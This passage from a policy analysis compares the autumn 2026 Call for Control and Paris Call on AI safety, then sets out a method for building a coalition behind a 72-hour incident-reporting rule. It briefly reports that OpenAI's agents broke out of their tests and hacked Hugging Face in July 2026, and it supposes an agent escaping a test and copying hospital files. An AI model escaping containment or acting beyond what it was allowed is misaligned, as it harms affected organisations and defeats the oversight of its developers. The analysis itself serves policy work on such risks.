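| Signed only the Paris Call (Dutch list) | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |

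The companies on the Canadian list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil society signatories are the French institute Ifri, the research organisation LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect. As Stanciuc notes, Google and Meta did not sign. xAI and all Chinese developers are also missing from both lists.

### What changed between the two texts

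| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators with sufficient access | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Standards | Governments coordinate them | All signatories work on a common framework for evaluation and risk management |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
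| Capability thresholds | States meet when models cross them | No mention |
| Help for other regions | Scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation | More accessible evaluation methods and results |
| Control of AI | AI must remain under human direction | Developers can shut down models they control |
| Test results | No mention | Signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
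| Whistleblowers | No mention | Governments offer confidential channels |
| Liability | No mention | Governments recognise that laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |

The demands for common standards and incident sharing survived, and the Paris text has more detail on both. The largest loss was the international institution. In September it had three named functions, but in November the signatories agreed only to explore whether some mechanism for sharing information might be useful. Their text does not mention a role for the UN in setting standards or convening states.

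The commitment to outside testing also became weaker, though the text is not entirely consistent. In one passage, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, with independent evaluation by third parties. In the passage specific to developers, the companies support such evaluation only where appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company could presumably cite the second passage to refuse an evaluator.

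Some additions are more demanding than anything in the Call. Developers promised ways to shut down their models "including during training and internal use", which covers the period before release that the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out. The promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it excludes models that people have already downloaded. The companies also acknowledged the risk from *abliteration*, a technique for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. But they promised nothing specific about it, even though several of them release or host open models.

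Without the earlier drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell who asked for which change. The companies may have weakened the text, since phrases such as "within their control" read like the work of company lawyers. But France also replaced Norway and Finland as the main sponsor, and an American cabinet member joined the discussion. France had not signed the Call in September and may have disliked the idea of a new institution for its own reasons.

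The comparison is also slightly unfair to the Paris text. It was easy for governments to demand a lot in September because they were making demands of companies that had not agreed to anything, while in November the companies were describing what they themselves would do.

### Incident reporting in the two texts

For the sample rule, the Paris Call is more useful in substance but more hesitant in tone:

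| Part of the rule | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Not specified | Companies, among others |
| Who receives the report | Not specified | Governments or other companies |
| What they report | Serious safety incidents | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and warning signs of serious harm |
| Deadline | None | None, but information should be "timely" |
| Penalty for not reporting | None | None |

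The signatories commit in general terms to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but on the details they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing information about them. Under that wording, a company could support the idea for years without reporting any incidents.

However, they would share an unusually broad range of information. The Paris text includes control incidents and warning signs even if no harm has followed, whereas California's law mostly applies once somebody has been hurt, and the EU's duty may not apply to a model still in testing. The text, which both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed, is therefore a fairly good description of the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests and hacked Hugging Face.

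If one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and copied files from a hospital in Oslo without harming any patients, the Paris text would plainly cover the escape. But OpenAI would have to work out which Norwegian office to tell, and it could wait two weeks and still argue that its report was timely. Norway could fix much of this without another declaration by naming an office to receive reports, proposing a 72-hour deadline and asking the ten companies to accept both in writing. If OpenAI refused, it would have to explain why a declaration it signed in November did not extend to telling a government about an incident at one of its country's hospitals.

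### The missing word "verification"

The French and Canadian governments published slightly different versions of the declaration. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version of the sentence does not mention verification. Verification presumably means outside checks on whether a company or state has kept its promises, which is one of the hardest subjects in any AI agreement.

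The most likely explanation is an ordinary mix-up over drafts. Canada's page is timed at 13:40 in Ottawa (19:40 in Paris), 55 minutes before the French one, and someone may have added the word in between. Canada updated its page later that evening without adding the word, but an official correcting the list of signatories could easily have missed it. The Dutch version, published the next day, includes the word.

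Canada may have objected, but this seems unlikely because Prime Minister Mark Carney had signed the Call for Control, which asked for an institution able to "enable verification". Neither government appears to have explained the difference.

The word probably makes little practical difference. In the full Dutch text it appears only in that sentence, which describes what the discussion had highlighted. The commitments that follow provide for independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities with or without the word, so a company that signed the longer version took on no extra duty. A coalition quoting the declaration should still use the French or Dutch version, because a record that governments and developers agreed on the urgency of verification could help in a later negotiation.

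### Why so few governments signed in Paris

Only five of the twenty countries that launched the Call for Control are on the Dutch list. The list also has four new countries, including three of the six that Stanciuc had named as missing in September. It includes four G7 countries, compared with two at the launch of the Call.

The way the organisers collected signatures probably explains much of the drop in the number of governments. Støre and Stubb asked governments to endorse a short text, while Macron held a single meeting of about 50 people, many of them executives and researchers. Some of the fifteen missing governments may never have been invited. No public guest list shows which governments refused and which were never asked.

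The content may have discouraged others. The Paris signatories commit to publishing evaluation findings, and the governments among them also commit to offering channels for whistleblowers. This is more work than endorsing a call, particularly for a country with no body that tests models. The declaration also offers such countries less, because it replaces access to scientific capacity with access to methods and results. That could have mattered to Kenya and South Africa, but Sierra Leone signed anyway.

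The European Commission had a more specific reason for caution, because its AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic at the time and a joint declaration with the two companies could have looked awkward. This would not explain why Germany and Spain did not sign, since Finland, France and the Netherlands are also EU members and did.

The evidence for another possible explanation, American pressure, is weak. The United States took part without signing, and some governments may have taken that as a signal not to sign. But Canada, Japan and Britain signed, though all three have a great deal to lose from a quarrel with Washington. Bessent's presence could even have reassured them that the meeting was not directed against the United States.

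### CeSIA's criticism and the signatories' case

The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, Stanciuc reports. The text largely supports this criticism. It contains no penalties or deadlines and, as Stanciuc points out, no shared limits on risk, so each developer can still decide for itself how dangerous a model may be. The promise of strict compliance depends on national standards for frontier models, which most authorities have not set. The promise therefore adds little to what a developer must already do in the EU, and may require nothing in a country without such standards.

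Macron made the case for the declaration on X, writing that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. "Everyone" was an exaggeration, since Bessent took part but the United States did not sign. The signatories argue that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier AI alone. This is a good reason to cooperate, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody can enforce the result.

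A better defence is that some of the promises are specific enough for outsiders to check. By next summer, journalists could ask each of the nine governments whether it had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. They could also ask whether the shared repository of test results existed and who had contributed to it.

The declaration cannot compel anyone, as CeSIA rightly says, but like the Seoul pledge it could still prepare the way for a law. The three EU governments among the nine have the clearest route. They could press the Commission to add control incidents and warning signs to the Code of Practice at its next review, and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have already accepted the principle.

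### After Paris

The Paris signatories described their declaration as a "structured framework for cooperation", but they did not create a secretariat, name a coordinator or set a date to meet again. No further signatures seem to have followed the Dutch list by early December. The existing network of testing institutes, which the declaration names, could do some of the technical work. Eight of the network's ten founding members are on at least one of the two lists of signatories. But the declaration gives the network no deadline, and the network has no authority to pursue companies that do nothing.

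A wider agreement came up again two weeks later, on 23 November, at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a multilateral framework within a year. This gave the Call's third demand its first target date, but his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

Support at the UN is also less solid than the September list suggests. Canada, Australia and the EU's members voted against the Russian draft in late November. They may still want an international institution, but not one whose terms Russia drafts. Meeting the Secretary-General's deadline will require a sponsor whom both sides of that vote can accept.

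In September Stanciuc reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. By the Paris meeting, 10 Downing Street was describing a somewhat narrower aim of putting AI at the top of the agenda and advancing work on international standards. Eight of the G20's countries and the EU have signed at least one of the two autumn texts. The United States and China have signed neither, and either could block consensus. Britain could still ask each of the other members to name the office that receives incident reports in its country, since a contact list does not require a global institution.

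## How can one find the actors able to build a coalition?

A coalition for the sample rule could begin by writing to every government that signed the Call for Control. Most would probably reply politely, and the coalition would still not know which of them could get a developer to report anything. It does better to start from the behaviour it wants to change and work back to the people who can change it:

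1. Write down the behaviour, and whose behaviour it is.
2. List those who would have to comply and those who could block the rule.
3. Record each candidate's stated position, levers, memberships and past votes.
4. Look for *broker states*, which belong to several rival camps or have their trust.
5. Look for convenors with time left in office, staff and money.
6. Add scientists, campaigners, firms and insurers.
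7. Estimate the smallest coalition that would make a difference.

The steps draw on research into norms, voting and social networks, but nobody has tested the whole sequence on past negotiations.

### Who has to act, and who can stop them

Under the sample rule, a frontier developer's safety team reports to a public authority within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a serious incident. A coalition that doesn't first specify the behaviour it wants tends to attract people who care about AI safety in general, and finds out months later that many of them wanted a different rule.

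Only a few companies would have to comply. Those that did not sign the Paris Call, such as Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, need more of the coalition's attention than OpenAI and Anthropic, which did.

The US and Chinese governments are the main ones that could block the rule. The European Commission could also delay it by refusing to widen the definition in the EU's Code of Practice. The coalition should write each one's objection next to its name, because a government that objects to one clause may support the rest. Washington, for instance, objects to global governance of AI but proposed incident alerts to Beijing.

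The entry for a possible supporter can be short. Kenya's might read:

- *Position:* President William Ruto signed the Call for Control, which asks for shared reporting of serious incidents.
- *Lever:* an AI bill before parliament, which could require copies of reports filed elsewhere.
- *Memberships:* a founder of the network of testing institutes. France also included Kenya in the G7 discussions at Évian, as Tanner and colleagues note.
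- *Past votes:* unknown on the Russian draft in the Second Committee.

Each line needs a date and a source, since some of it will be wrong within a year.

### Twelve states and five memberships

Membership lists are surprisingly hard to check. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads, had 38 founding members by November 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Several sources each name some of them:

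- China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in its account of the signing ceremony, names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia.
- TV BRICS's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation* (2026) adds ten, including Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa.
- AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Serbia and Venezuela.
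- Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight that signed at the end of July, among them Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia.

That makes 26, which leaves twelve unnamed. AsiaOne counted ten African states among the original 29, and only two of those are on the lists above, so Kenya could be one of the other eight. Given that count, it is odd that speakers in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought the organisation had few African members. Two or three of the unnamed founders are Asian, so it is also uncertain whether Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are founders.

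Tanner and colleagues name the ten partners that joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in June 2026. Australia, Singapore and Britain had signed at its launch in December 2025, and the UAE signed in January 2026.

In the table, a question mark means that an entry is unconfirmed. "EU" means that a state takes part only through the European Union, and the last column excludes such participation. The Paris column follows the Dutch government's list, and the network column shows founding members.

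| State | Call for Control | Paris Call | Pax Silica | WAICO | Testing network | Second Committee vote | Confirmed memberships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | 3 |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | 3 |
| Kenya | Yes | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? | 2 |
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes | ? | No | ? | 2 |
| Estonia | Yes | No | EU | No | EU | Against | 1 |
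| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | EU | Against | 3 |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Against | 3 |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Against | 3 |
| Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No | EU | Against | 2 |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No | Against | 2 |
| South Africa | Yes | No | ? | Yes | No | ? | 2 |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Against | 3 |

The votes come from EconoTimes, which reports only some of them. The votes of Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands are inferred from Ireland's statement for the whole EU, and the roll call could still show that one of them voted differently. The five unknown votes belong to the states whose positions are hardest to guess. A coalition should look them up before it approaches anyone, because a government that voted for the Russian draft will want to hear about capacity-building first.

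Counting memberships does little to show which states could build a coalition. Six of the twelve states belong to three groups each, and the Netherlands would lead with four if participation through the EU counted. But the Netherlands, Australia, Canada and Britain mostly meet one another in these groups. Kazakhstan is the only state in the table with a confirmed place in both the American and the Chinese group.

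### Measuring who links the camps

Network researchers measure this with *betweenness*, which adds up how often a member of a network lies on the shortest route between two others. If a pair has two equally short routes and a state is on one of them, that state scores half a point for the pair.

Consider a network of five states in which a line joins any two that are both in Pax Silica or both in WAICO. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan are in Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan, South Africa and Belarus are in WAICO. (This assumes that South Africa has stayed out of Pax Silica, which is likely given its poor relations with Washington.) The network looks like a bow tie with Kazakhstan as the knot. Germany and the Netherlands can each reach South Africa and Belarus only through Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan therefore scores 4, one for each pair of states that can reach each other only through it, and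 the other states score 0.

Now add lines for the Call for Control, which all of them except Belarus signed. Germany and the Netherlands gain a direct line to South Africa. To reach Belarus, each can now go through either Kazakhstan or South Africa, so those two states score half a point for each of the two remaining pairs:

| | Pax Silica and WAICO only | With the Call for Control added |
|---|---|---|
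| Kazakhstan | 4 | 1 |
| South Africa | 0 | 1 |
| Germany, the Netherlands, Belarus | 0 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on which forums the drawing includes. If it included the UN, every state would have a line to every other and all the scores would fall to zero. A high score therefore shows where a state might be useful, but someone still has to check whether its officials actually talk to both sides.

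Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister responsible for AI, signed the Chinese-led agreement in Shanghai. He also signed the American statement on AI opportunity in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. A coalition could give one office in Astana a one-page severity scale and ask it to find out what the Chinese and American sides each dislike about the scale. It should ask for little more, because Kazakhstan has no institute in the testing network and Washington may yet press its partners to choose between the two sides.

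The other five starting candidates offer different things:

- *Singapore* has technical staff who have run joint tests of models, and it works closely with Washington without having quarrelled with Beijing. It is the best candidate to draft the definitions. Liu also sees the non-alignment of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc to which it belongs, as a possible basis for a balanced coalition.
- *Kenya* can speak for countries that suffer incidents without hosting developers, and its bill could make the rule binding there.
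- *The UAE* has money and will host the AI summit in 2028. But it has tied its AI plans closely to the United States, so Beijing may not see it as neutral.
- *Estonia* has the fewest memberships in the table, but its UN ambassador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue. He knows what 163 delegations said they wanted.
- *The Netherlands* signed both autumn texts and can press the Commission from inside the EU. It has no link to the Chinese organisation.

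Three of the six also meet company executives in a newer body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union helped to launch in July 2026. It has about 44 members. According to Tanner and colleagues, they include Estonia, Kazakhstan and Singapore, as well as Microsoft's Brad Smith, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Google's James Manyika. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so incident reporting is a topic for informal conversation at its meetings. But Google has not signed the Paris Call, so such a conversation with one of its senior executives may be worth having.

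### Convenors, and how much one diplomat matters

A broker carries messages between camps, while a convenor brings people together and keeps them working afterwards, which takes more staff. Norway is an obvious candidate for convenor because its prime minister started the Call for Control and its next general election is not until September 2029. It now needs an official who works on the rule full-time.

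Spain is also worth approaching, though it isn't in the table. With Costa Rica, it steered the talks on the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. According to the United Nations, Spain also offered to host the panel's first meeting in person when the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. Hosting would mean paying for the meeting, so the offer is a fairly good sign of interest.

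Political scientists disagree about how much individuals matter in negotiations. Jonas Tallberg argues in *The Power of the Chair* (2010) that a chair can find agreements that the parties would miss. Delegations tell the chair things they hide from one another, and the chair controls the order of business and often the draft. The chair can also use these advantages to favour one side. Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, presided over the last part of the UN talks on the law of the sea, which ended in 1982 with a treaty that still governs most uses of the oceans. Singapore was small, but it had a stake in the outcome because its prosperity depended on open shipping lanes.

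Andrew Moravcsik is more sceptical. *A New Statecraft?* (1999) examined five major treaty negotiations in the European Community and found that Community officials seldom made a decisive difference, because governments already had the information and ideas they needed. Those governments were rich neighbours with large diplomatic services and decades of dealing with each other. American and Chinese officials know much less about each other's AI incidents, and many smaller governments have nobody who follows the subject. A good chair probably matters more under those conditions, but his findings are still a reason not to build a plan around one gifted ambassador.

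### Scientists, campaigners, firms and insurers

Norm entrepreneurs, who push for a new norm before most states want it, can be individuals as well as governments. Kingdon, whose theory of policy windows came up earlier, thought that successful policy entrepreneurs combine a claim to be heard, political connections or negotiating skill, and persistence. A coalition can look for these qualities in a person as easily as in a ministry.

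Yoshua Bengio, for example, passes the first two easily. He co-chairs the UN panel and founded LawZero, one of the civil society bodies that signed the Paris Call. But the panel is not allowed to recommend policies, and if he campaigned for a particular rule, governments that dislike it could accuse the panel of bias. The coalition should ask him what counts as a loss of control and find somebody else to lobby for the 72 hours.

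Campaign groups can do things that diplomats cannot, such as publishing a list of companies that refuse to report. GPD recommends combining a popular movement with specialist groups and with diplomacy led by middle powers. It also points to the technology workers who supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Such workers could matter a lot to the sample rule because they may be the only people who know about an incident their employer has not reported.

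These groups are easy to overrate, partly because they write many of the accounts of their own campaigns. In *NGO Diplomacy* (2008), a study of environmental negotiations, Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell warn against treating activity or access as influence. They look for a change in the text or in a government's position, then ask whether it would have happened without the group. For example, a group that says it shaped the Paris Call should be able to identify a sentence in it that resulted from the group's work.

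The best companies to recruit may be those that AI incidents have harmed. Hugging Face could tell a sceptical minister what it would have done in July with an earlier warning about OpenAI's agents. Hospitals and port operators that use AI have similar reasons to want early warnings. Their cyber insurers see claims for incidents that no developer has reported, and could tell an authority when developers' reports don't match the losses. The insurers would have to remove clients' names first, and some will refuse because the data are commercially valuable.

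### How small can the coalition be?

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), William Riker argued that under certain conditions politicians form *minimum winning coalitions*, which would stop winning if any member left. Any additional member would take a share of the winnings without being needed. The conditions include full information and a contest in which one side gains only what the other loses.

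For a buying condition, "winning" means that a developer would rather report than lose its customers. Suppose that reporting costs a developer €3.2 million a year in staff and legal risk, and that it makes these yearly profits on government contracts:

| Government | Profit |
|---|---|
| Canada | €2.0 million |
| Netherlands | €1.0 million |
| Norway | €0.8 million |
| Singapore | €0.7 million |

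Any three of these governments are enough if one of them is Canada, but no two are. Without Canada, the other three together reach only €2.5 million, so Canada is indispensable, and anyone who wants to break the coalition will approach the Canadian government first. If all four join, the coalition can survive the loss of any one member except Canada. To survive Canada's departure too, it would need new members whose contracts are worth more than €0.7 million in total.

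The cost of the rule affects the answer much more than recruitment does. If the developer already fills in the form for California and only has to send a copy, the extra cost might be €100,000, and any one of the four governments would be enough. This is a strong reason to start by asking for copies of existing reports.

Riker's argument for staying small doesn't apply to incident reporting, because an extra member doesn't reduce what the others get and may supply reports they would not otherwise see. So a coalition should have more than the minimum number of members, so that it can survive a defection. Kenya would add almost nothing to the profits in the example, but without a member like Kenya the group might write a definition of "serious" that doesn't cover the clinics.

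George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that groups achieve deeper cooperation when they start with the most committed states and admit others later, because if everyone joins at the beginning, the least enthusiastic members help set the level of ambition. Liu, who also prefers small groups, adds that members need not have identical laws as long as their mechanisms provide equivalent security and accountability. The Netherlands could then rely on EU law, Kenya on its own statute and Norway on a clause in its contracts.

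The argument for universal membership is that states that join late have no say in writing the rule. Governments that felt excluded from a Western group would also have an obvious alternative to turn to in Shanghai. A reasonable compromise is to let a small group write the first draft, if it includes states from several regions and publishes the draft early enough for others to change it.

For the sample rule, Norway could convene the first group, in which Singapore would draft the text, the Netherlands would approach the Commission, Kenya would try the rule in its own law, and Kazakhstan would take drafts to Washington and Beijing. None of these countries has agreed to this, and their profiles are only a reason to ask them.

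### How the method can mislead

Signing an agreement takes a government little effort. Xinhua reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement on its own AI organisation, nearly four months after the signing ceremony. The other 37 founding members had so far only signed. A stronger sign of commitment is the money, parliamentary time or staff time that a government devotes to the agreement afterwards. For the sample rule, the easiest serious test is to ask each signatory of the Call for the name and telephone number of the office that would receive a report.

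Voting records also need careful reading. The United Nations (2025) lists how each state voted in the Second Committee the previous year, and its notes record that Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia later said they had intended to vote for a draft. Many states do not vote. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, so 72 of the 193 members cast no vote. Some may have wanted to avoid annoying the United States, but small missions often have nobody free to attend. One can reduce the risk of misreading a state's position by reading the corrections and comparing several votes on AI before drawing a conclusion from one.

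Ministers and presidents change, and most signatures on the Call are personal in practice. Estonia votes in March 2027 and Finland elects a new parliament in April, so Kristen Michal and Petteri Orpo, the prime ministers who signed, could both be out of office before the Geneva summit in June. Kenya holds its presidential election that August. The term of Finland's other signatory, President Alexander Stubb, runs until 2030. A coalition should find out whether a career official has the subject in their job description and whether the main opposition party has spoken against it. If there is such an official and the opposition has not objected, the commitment will probably outlast the leader who made it.

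A state's memberships can overstate or understate its influence. Costa Rica signed neither of the autumn texts at launch and had joined only Pax Silica by the summer, so it would score one or two in the table. Yet it co-led the negotiations that produced the UN's two main AI bodies. A state with four memberships may send a junior diplomat who only reads out a statement. The best check is to choose one agreed text, find a clause that changed during the talks, and ask three people who were there who changed it. If they all name the same person, the coalition should contact that person first, whichever country they come from.
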